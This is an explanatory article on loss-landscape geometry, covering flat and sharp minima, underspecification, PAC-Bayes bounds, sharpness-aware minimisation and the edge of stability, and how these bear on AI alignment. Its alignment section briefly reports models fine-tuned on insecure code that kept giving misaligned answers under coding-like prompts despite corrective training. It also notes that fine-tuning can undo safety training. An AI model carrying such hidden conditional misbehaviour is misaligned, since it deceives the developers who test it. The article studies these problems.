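# Loss-landscape geometry, the stability of neural network solutions, and AI alignment

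## Why training has many solutions, and what makes one stable

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training error as a function of all the network's adjustable numbers. Mathematicians and physicists study the shape of this landscape because it constrains where training can end, and a large network has a vast number of equally good places for it to end. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, think the shape matters for their problem too. Two networks can pass the same tests for different reasons, and can therefore behave differently in new situations.

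A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest networks have trillions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters w slightly downhill, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the slope on all the data at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples.

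Developers train language models in at least two rounds. Pre-training fits the model to a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant or to make the assistant refuse dangerous requests. Each round ends at a solution, which here means a parameter setting with low loss, together with its immediate neighbourhood.

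Networks have so many solutions partly because different parameters can compute exactly the same function. For example, in a network whose units output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input through, doubling the weights into one unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) uses such symmetries to explain why the best solutions of a large network typically form connected valleys rather than isolated points.

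Like redundancy, slack in the data produces many solutions with the same loss, but only slack can change what a network does. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, including random ones. A network this flexible can match its training examples in many ways that disagree on other inputs.

### An example with two parameters

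The smallest useful case of redundancy is the network f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Give it one training example, input 1 with correct answer 1, and take half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(ab − 1)²

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, analyse networks that multiply their input by any number of weights. With two weights, a and b, the loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These solutions form a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), and the network computes f(x) = x at every point on it.

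The points differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, holds this information: its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Here the second derivatives are b² in a alone, a² in b alone, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed one. On the curve ab = 1 the mixed derivative equals 1, so the Hessian is

[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ]

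Its determinant is a²b² − 1, which is zero on the curve, so one eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the other is a² + b². (*Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) gives a general formula for losses that depend on the product of two weights, and it reduces to the same two eigenvalues.) The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss doesn't change, and the other belongs to the direction straight across it.

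The larger eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Sharpness means this largest eigenvalue unless another measure is named. The point (10, 0.1) is therefore about fifty times as sharp as (1, 1), even though both compute the same function. Anyone who uses sharpness to predict how well a network generalises has to account for this.

The zero eigenvalue is an example of degeneracy, which means that the loss changes more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, in some directions. Real networks are highly degenerate. Huang and Deng describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, as in the two-parameter example but with many more flat directions.

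Gradient descent has to stop somewhere on a curve of solutions, whereas Bayesian statistics spreads probability over the whole valley around the curve. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each parameter setting gives to the data. The result, scaled to add up to one, is the posterior, which puts more probability where the valley is wide. For the same small tolerance in the loss, the valley is about a seventh as wide at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). With an even prior, a short stretch of the curve near (10, 0.1) therefore gets about a seventh as much probability as an equally short stretch near (1, 1). The learning coefficient, the central quantity in singular learning theory (Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in degenerate models), is based on the volumes of such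 low-loss regions.

### Underspecification

The standard term for slack in the data is underspecification. The curve ab = 1 cannot illustrate it, since all points on the curve behave alike. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the test data. Scoring a network on held-back examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, cannot distinguish these predictors, because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples and share their gaps.

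D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model to show how different solutions can fit the same data. In the standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they can determine only that rate, not β and D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a day (an illustrative figure, not theirs). Then β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. The share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15 per cent in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. More early case counts would not distinguish between the two.

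The same thing happens with two weights that each multiply a separate input. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let every training example have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and correct answer 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) make the network rely only on x₁ and the weights (0, 1) only on x₂, so their outputs differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Levine retells a well-known example in which researchers trained an agent on a video game whose goal was to fetch a coin. The coin lay at the far right in every training level, and the agent learned to move right and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin.

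The Hessian in this side-by-side network has eigenvalues 0 and 2 at every solution, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally sharp, but they behave differently. On the earlier curve, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ fiftyfold in sharpness but behave the same. Neither curvature at a solution nor behaviour on new inputs therefore determines the other by itself. If the two are related in real networks, the cause must be other properties of those networks and how people train them.

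In the paper's 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies scored about 75.9 per cent on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a spread of roughly a tenth of a point. Their scores varied much more on corrupted versions of the images.

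In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-back examples from the training source. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A model that answers "yes" whenever two sentences share their words gets all of these pairs wrong, but does well enough on most ordinary pairs. McCoy and colleagues thought the variation probably arose because the loss surface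 has many equally attractive minima, a conjecture they inferred from accuracy scores.

Training many copies of a network from different random seeds and keeping the one that does best on an unfamiliar test may not find one that also does well on other tests. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines image classifiers for which it can be proved that no change to an image below a certain size alters the answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that were most robust in this sense on one test set tended to do well on a second. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the two sets fell as low as 31.1 per cent, so a seed that did well on one set often did less well on the other.

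Larger language models may agree somewhat more across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from different seeds by their KL divergence. This measures how far a probability distribution q is from another, p, as the average under p of log(p/q), and is zero only when the two are the same. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones, which is a little discouraging if the concern is how models behave in rare situations. Internal organisation is more uniform across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models from different seeds had remarkably similar large-scale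 organisation, and differed most clearly in the stages by which one structure formed.

### Four meanings of "stable"

People may mean any of four properties when they call a solution stable. These properties are easy to confuse because some of them occur together in simple cases.

*Optimiser stability* means that gradient descent stays near a solution once it gets there. Close to a solution of sharpness S, each step multiplies the parameters' displacement along the sharpest direction by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is greater than 2/η, the displacement grows and changes sign at every step, and as Kreisler and colleagues note, gradient descent cannot converge to such a point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on S is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), though both have zero loss.

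*Robustness to parameter changes* means that small random changes to the weights do little harm. Adding 0.1 to b at (1, 1) raises the product to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) doubles the product and raises the loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much. This robustness matters when developers round a model's weights to save memory, because rounding changes the weights slightly.

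*Persistence* means that further training does not move the model away from what it has learned. It depends on the new training data as well as on the old solution. Suppose we now fine-tune the model to answer 2 for input 1, with a learning rate of 0.01. One step from (1, 1) changes the product ab to only 1.02, but one step from (10, 0.1) changes it to 2.0002, which replaces the old behaviour. The sharper solution persists less in this example, but this is not true in general. A flat direction can also make a solution less persistent, by letting the network change which input it relies on. In the side-by-side network, fine-tuning could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along a perfectly flat line, switching the network from one input to the other while the original training loss stayed at zero.

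*Behavioural stability* means that the model keeps behaving as it did in training under distribution shift, when the inputs change. The agent in the coin game lacked this stability if we describe its behaviour as collecting coins, but not if we describe it as moving right. Whether a behaviour has held up under a shift depends on what the developers wanted, and we can't determine this by measuring the loss on the original data when the data fit both descriptions.

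### Which of these matter for alignment

Here, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its developers intend. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, and both definitions leave open whose intentions ought to count. It is hard to tell what a system is trying to do, because nobody can yet read a goal from a network's weights with confidence. In practice, researchers judge by behaviour, mostly in situations they thought to test.

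Behavioural stability matters most directly because developers cannot train on every situation a system will meet. Persistence matters almost as directly, because developers, customers and sometimes attackers keep training models after the safety work is finished. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. They infer that current methods leave only shallow structures in the model, but this is an interpretation of the measurements.

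Persistent behaviour is only desirable if the model has learned the right thing. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond coding, and then tried to correct this by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The retrained models passed the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers in a small share of cases when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

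Optimiser stability and robustness to parameter changes are properties of the parameters and the training loss, and a deceptive model could have them as easily as an honest one. They bear on alignment only indirectly. Optimiser stability limits which solutions training can reach, and either property might correlate with persistence or good behaviour in networks of realistic size. Researchers can measure both properties on a finished model without knowing what it will face next, which partly explains the interest in them.

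### From data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the most explicit case that loss-landscape geometry matters for alignment. They argue that developers align models mainly by choosing training data, which shape the geometry of the loss landscape. That geometry shapes what the network learns during training, which in turn determines how it behaves in new situations. If each of these links holds in enough detail, someone could in principle predict problems from the data and the landscape.

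Each claim has a nearly trivial version and a stronger version that would be useful. The data shape the loss landscape because the loss is an average over the training data, but the useful claim is that researchers can tell which feature of the data produced which feature of the landscape. Geometry shapes what a network learns under any training method that follows slopes. The stronger claim is that training favours the same regions as the Bayesian posterior, which is less certain. The theory's theorems concern the posterior, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD need not find the parameters that rank highest under the posterior, and Levine calls the match between SGD and the posterior a central open question. Finally, a network's parameters fix its output on every input, so in one sense what it has learned determines what it does. Alignment needs a measurement of the trained network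 from which researchers could predict how it will act in an unfamiliar situation.

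## Flat and sharp minima

A network generalises when it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Since the 1990s, some researchers have suspected that flat minima, the solutions with low sharpness, generalise better than sharp ones. If so, flatness would help explain why training so often ends at a good solution when many bad ones fit the training data equally well.

### The case for flatness

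Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in 1997 on the grounds that they take fewer bits to describe. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the error stays roughly constant, as reported in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Because the error changes little within such a region, the weights can be rounded coarsely. In the two-parameter example, the valley is about seven times as wide at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), so specifying the position across it takes nearly three fewer bits at (1, 1).

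A short description is evidence against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples. At most 2ᵏ solutions have a description of k bits. If k is small compared with the number of examples, it is very unlikely that even one of them would fit the examples by chance.

PAC-Bayes bounds turn this intuition into a theorem ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Choose a probability distribution P over the parameters before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every distribution Q over the parameters satisfies

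E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here L̂ is the error on the training examples and L is the expected error on new examples from the same source, both on a scale from 0 to 1. E_Q is the average over parameters drawn from Q. People usually call P the prior and Q the posterior, although Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

If Q put all its probability on a single parameter setting, its KL divergence from a continuous prior would be infinite and the bound would be useless. So we spread Q out, by adding Gaussian noise of width σ to the trained weights. If the prior is Gaussian too, with width s, each direction in parameter space contributes

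ln(s/σ) + (σ² + m²)/2s² − ½

to the KL divergence, where m is how far the solution lies from the centre of the prior in that direction. As long as σ is below s, wider noise makes this smaller and the bound tighter. But noise also raises the average training loss, by about ½σ²h in a direction with curvature h. In a flat minimum h is small, so Q can be wide while the training loss stays low, which is the reason Huang and Deng also give for the link between flatness and these bounds.

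Suppose we let the noise across the valley raise the loss by 0.01. At (1, 1) the noise can have a width of 0.1, but at (10, 0.1) only 0.014. The sharper point therefore pays about 2 more in the logarithmic term. (Squared error can exceed 1, so this shows the size of the term and is not a valid bound.)

By the same arithmetic, the bound is demanding for a large network. With 50,000 examples, the square root stays below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 100,000. For a million parameters, that allows 0.1 per parameter, so the noise must be roughly 70 per cent as wide as the prior in a typical direction. The network must therefore tolerate almost any change to most of its weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noted that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for current networks, meaning that they permit an error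 of 100 per cent or more, but credited Dziugaite and Roy with a reasonably tight PAC-Bayes bound in 2017.

Interest in flatness grew after Keskar and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on large batches generalised worse than networks trained on small ones, and that the large-batch solutions were sharper. They measured sharpness as the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of the solution. The finding suggests that sharpness harms generalisation, but batch size could have caused both differences without sharpness affecting generalisation. Jiang and colleagues warn against this kind of inference from experiments that vary one or two training settings.

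### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues based an objection on the fact that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. In a network that multiplies its input by two weights, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the minimum fifty times as sharp, but the network generalises exactly as well because the product of the weights is unchanged.

"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" proves that, in networks of ReLU units, the common kind that pass on only positive inputs, rescaling the layers can raise the sharpness of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian above any chosen value without changing the network's output. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once. For every such network that generalises well, there is therefore another that generalises equally well and is as sharp as we like.

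Measuring the volume of the flat region does not distinguish (1, 1) from (10, 0.1). Both points lie in the low-loss valley along the curve ab = 1, which narrows in proportion to 1/a as a grows. The integral of 1/a from 1 to infinity diverges, so the valley has infinite area, and both minima get the same infinite value. Dinh and colleagues proved that the flat region has infinite volume at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

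Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, observe that rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the two-parameter example, a² + b² is at least 2ab, which equals 2 on the curve, so no solution is flatter than (1, 1). Rescaling can therefore produce sharp solutions that generalise well, but not flat solutions that generalise badly, so the objection leaves open whether flatness is sufficient for generalisation.

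PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid for the same reason. A loose bound at (10, 0.1) is still true, and we can compute a tighter one for the same function at (1, 1). The prior also fixes a scale for the weights in advance. Dinh and colleagues further argue that changing how the function depends on its parameters can make chosen minima either flatter or sharper, so flatness means little until we specify the parametrisation.

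### Measures that ignore rescaling

The natural reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by allowing each weight to change in proportion to its own magnitude. For small changes, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the magnitudes of the two weights it refers to. On the curve ab = 1, every entry then becomes 1:

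[ 1  1 ]
[ 1  1 ]

The eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at every point, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) now get the same score. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the score is also unchanged by the main rescalings in modern image classifiers, including those built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

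Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its final outputs lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after bringing the outputs to a standard scale.

Different invariant measures of sharpness can rank solutions in opposite ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a simple network in which each input has its own coefficient, the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average loss increase under random changes is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case increase depends on the largest of those values. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) have sums of 1 and 1.2, so the first set is flatter by the average measure.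 Their maxima are 1 and 0.3, so the second set is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when they all matter a little, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the data.

Huang and Deng suggest that local entropy, a count of the low-loss solutions near a given one, resolves the rescaling problem. It probably resolves only part of the problem for ordinary networks, because the scale of the weights still affects which solutions count as "near".

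### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Researchers have also tried to make training produce flat solutions on purpose. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced the best-known method, usually shortened to SAM, which lowers the loss and the sharpness together. In its standard form, each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples at the current weights w.
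2. Move a fixed distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖. This is roughly the worst point within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from step 3.

The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The two-parameter example shows its benefit. Suppose training is hopping across the valley near (10, 0.1), between (10, 0.11) and (10, 0.09). Ordinary gradient descent pulls the large weight a down with a force of 0.011 at the first point and up with a force of 0.009 at the second, so the two nearly cancel. With SAM and ρ = 0.05, the downward pull is about 0.096 and the upward pull about 0.024, so a shrinks on balance and the network drifts along the valley towards the flatter point (1, 1).

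SAM often improves test performance, and Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work that found it particularly useful for image classifiers built on transformers. This does not show that flatness causes the improvement, because SAM changes the whole path of training and the resulting networks may differ in more than flatness.

### Comparing thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of which measures predict generalisation. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on two sets of small images, varying seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width. They computed about 40 measures for each network and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

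Jiang and colleagues' basic score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. This score can make a useless measure look good. A measure that detected only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed, would have scored 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduced that measure's score to 0.11.

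Sharpness-based measures did best overall, so this study supports the simple claim about flatness, at least for small convolutional networks. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong direction.

Averages can hide failures, though. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from that study, using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one set of training conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable on one of the two image sets, but none was reliable on both. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

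Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis matters because it allows for sharp networks that generalise well, so producing such networks by rescaling cannot refute it.

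| Networks compared | Relation of adaptive sharpness to test error |
|---|---|
| 56 transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on three shifted image sets |
| 50 of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned | No correlation above 0.04 |
| 200 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 | Strong within groups with the same data augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
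| 200 small transformers on CIFAR-10 | Not strongly positive even within groups; −0.68 for one version |

None of these results supported either hypothesis. The BERT result is especially relevant to underspecification because sharpness did not distinguish the models that handled unfamiliar sentence pairs from those that failed on them.

The flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unusual images, probably because they were fine-tuned with higher learning rates. CLIP is an image model pre-trained on a far larger collection than ImageNet, and its original features work well on unusual images. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate damages those features. It also tends to produce flatter solutions, because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the landscape is sharp. In other settings a high learning rate improves generalisation, which makes flatness look helpful. Andriushchenko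 and colleagues conclude that sharpness mostly correlates with training settings such as the learning rate, which can improve or worsen generalisation.

This is strong evidence against using sharpness as a general-purpose score, but weaker evidence that flatness has no effect, because these networks differ in many ways and their other differences could hide a small effect.

### When flatness provably helps

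Mathematicians can avoid this confounding by working with networks simple enough for proofs. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether *all* the flattest solutions of a two-layer ReLU network generalise. Their inputs were lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, and compared four versions of the network:

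| Version of the network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that the network adds to a unit's input. Without biases, every flattest solution generalises once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. If the network has biases, one of the flattest solutions memorises the training examples instead. For d = 30 and 100 examples, this solution is right on those 100 inputs and wrong on the other billion or so. Another solution is equally flat and makes no errors, so flatness is not enough to distinguish the best solution from the worst.

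If a unit without a bias is active on an input x, it is inactive on −x, so it responds to about half of all inputs and cannot respond to only one example. A bias can raise the unit's threshold until only one corner of the cube activates it. With one such unit per training example, the network can memorise the whole training set.

The most puzzling case is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity on each input. Some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise, but SAM still finds one that does. Something besides flatness must lead SAM to that solution, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it is. This is the clearest reason not to treat SAM's successes as proof that flatness causes generalisation.

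*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally when memorisation is compatible with flatness. It studies two-layer ReLU networks with biases and squared error, and counts a solution as flat if its sharpness is at most 2/η, the limit for stable gradient descent with learning rate η. The paper shows that flatness limits the total weight of the units, after each unit's weight is multiplied by a factor that depends on the square of the fraction of the data that activates it. If the inputs have moderate size, this factor is at most about a millionth for a unit that responds to one example in a thousand, so memorising single examples adds very little to the total.

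Whether units that add little sharpness can do much harm depends on where the data lie. If most points are deep inside the cloud of data, any unit that bends the function near them must also respond to many other points, so flatness restrains it. If the points lie on the surface of a sphere, a hyperplane can separate each one from all the rest, so a unit can respond to one point alone. Liang and colleagues construct flat networks that fit such data perfectly by memorising it. For data that lie on a mixture of m-dimensional balls, they prove that the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), however many dimensions the surrounding space has. This rate is slow. With m = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data.

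Whether flat solutions can overfit also depends on the loss function. For networks with a single numerical input and squared error, Qiao and Wang report an earlier proof that flat solutions cannot overfit, even when the labels are noisy. They show that this result does not hold for the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is positive if the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence. The curvature of this loss is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.00005 at z = 10. A network can therefore become flat by becoming very confident, whether or not it has learned anything.

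Qiao and Wang consider n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels, which may be pure noise. For any γ, they construct a network that fits every label with confidence z = γ and has sharpness of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 100 examples and γ = 30, that expression is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. As γ grows, the sharpness goes to zero while the network becomes more confident in the wrong label at every mislabelled point.

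They also found that flatness still helps under some conditions. If the network's outputs stay bounded and the size of its weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, n, the gap between training and test loss goes to zero. Flatness then improves the guarantee in the region where the true answer is uncertain. The excess error there falls at a rate of about n^(−2/5), close to the best any method can achieve for functions of this kind. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at the overconfident solutions, especially when there were many examples, but they have no proof that it must avoid them.

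Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two possible answers. Its curvature, like that of the logistic loss, shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The unfavourable result is therefore probably more relevant to language models, although a theorem about networks with one input supports few direct conclusions about them.

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) consider the whole set of parameters that training keeps visiting when the learning rate is too high for it to settle, rather than a single solution. They bound the worst generalisation gap in that set using a "sharpness dimension", which depends on how much each training step stretches or shrinks small displacements in every direction. Computing the bound requires all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, not just the largest one or their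 sum. They report supporting evidence from experiments on simple networks and on GPT-2, a small language model.

All these guarantees apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The definition of L in the PAC-Bayes bound includes this restriction. An agent that had learned to move right in the coin game could satisfy a very tight bound, because moving right would succeed on every new level with the coin at the far right. The bound would be just as tight if the designers later moved the coin, even though the agent could then miss it. Flatness therefore establishes, at most, that a network will perform well on inputs from the training distribution.

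## Which minima gradient descent can stay at

Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate, so training produces some flatness regardless of how flatness affects generalisation. This limit on sharpness follows from a short calculation. In real networks, it also shapes the path of training long before the end and affects some training examples more than others.

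### The 2/η limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is hx, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

and t steps multiply the original error by (1 − ηh)ᵗ. If ηh is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. If ηh is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Above 2, each step lands further away on the opposite side, and the error grows exponentially. Gradient descent can therefore stay at the minimum only if h is below 2/η.

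*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that on a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately. Gradient descent is unstable if even one direction is too steep for the learning rate, so stability depends on the largest curvature, called the sharpness. In the paper's example, the curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges in both directions, while 0.11 converges in the shallow direction and diverges in the steep one. Along a direction with zero curvature, each step multiplies the error by exactly 1, so the error doesn't change.

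In the two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a small error across the valley by 0.8 at (1, 1) and by about −9 at (10, 0.1). For positive weights, the minima on the curve ab = 1 are stable from about a = 0.22 to a = 4.47.

We can't use this calculation to predict where gradient descent goes after it leaves an unstable minimum, because the quadratic approximation fails further out. Training from (10, 0.11) with the same learning rate diverges, and by the fourth step the weights are near (−39, 55). From (5, 0.21), close to a solution of sharpness 25, the weights also swing back and forth across the valley, and the loss climbs from about 0.001 to more than 8. But the weight *a* shrinks during the swings, and within about 17 steps the weights are settling near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. Cohen and colleagues cite Lewkowycz and others, who had earlier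 found the same behaviour in neural networks and named it a "catapult".

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that a sensible choice of learning rate usually doesn't keep training away from the limit. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope on all the data at every step, and measured the sharpness throughout. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training, a regime they call the edge of stability.

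The sharpness of one of their networks, a small image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, more widely at each step, as the quadratic calculation predicts. After about 215 steps, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then started falling again, with many small rises along the way, whereas the quadratic calculation predicts that it would keep growing indefinitely.

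Cohen and colleagues then showed that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness. They trained a network to the edge of stability with a sharpness limit of 200, then cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit.

Avoiding the edge of stability altogether would take many more training steps. When VGG, a standard image classifier, was trained with an approximation of infinitesimally small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate small enough to remain stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which sets the stability limit at a sharpness of 12.5, training took 329 steps.

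Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven architectures on a subset of a standard image collection, and in a transformer trained on text. Momentum, a common modification that carries part of each step into the next, changes the limit. In its usual form, carrying over a fraction m raises the limit to (2 + 2m)/η. Sharpening is weaker, however, in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy the sharpness typically drops at the end of training, as the network becomes confident. They did not know why progressive sharpening happens, and they did not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

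### How the sharpness comes back down

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training at the edge does not blow up. They take as a reference a point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η and follow two numbers. The first, x, is the displacement from that point along the sharpest direction, u. The second, y, is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two constants set the strength of the opposing effects: α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The process then goes through four stages:

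1. While x is tiny, each step raises y by about ηα. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is positive, the factor 1 − ηS equals −(1 + ηy), so x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When x is large, the quadratic approximation misses an important part of the gradient, ½x²∇³L(u, u). This third-derivative term measures how the curvature along u changes from place to place, and it equals ½x²∇S. A downhill step therefore moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The change in y per step becomes η(α − βx²/2), which is negative once |x| exceeds √(2α/β).
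4. When the sharpness has fallen below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again.

The third-derivative term lowers sharpness because it depends on x², which has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Its effect therefore accumulates, while the ordinary pull reverses with every swing and averages out.

The run that started at (5, 0.21) shows the same mechanism. When a is much larger than b, the sharpest direction is almost exactly the b direction. If b = 1/a + x, the network's error is ax, and the slope of the loss with respect to a is x + ax². Over a swing to +x and a swing to −x, this slope averages ax², which always pulls a down. Damian and colleagues' formula ½x²∇S gives the same result, because the sharpness S is about a² and its derivative with respect to a is 2a.

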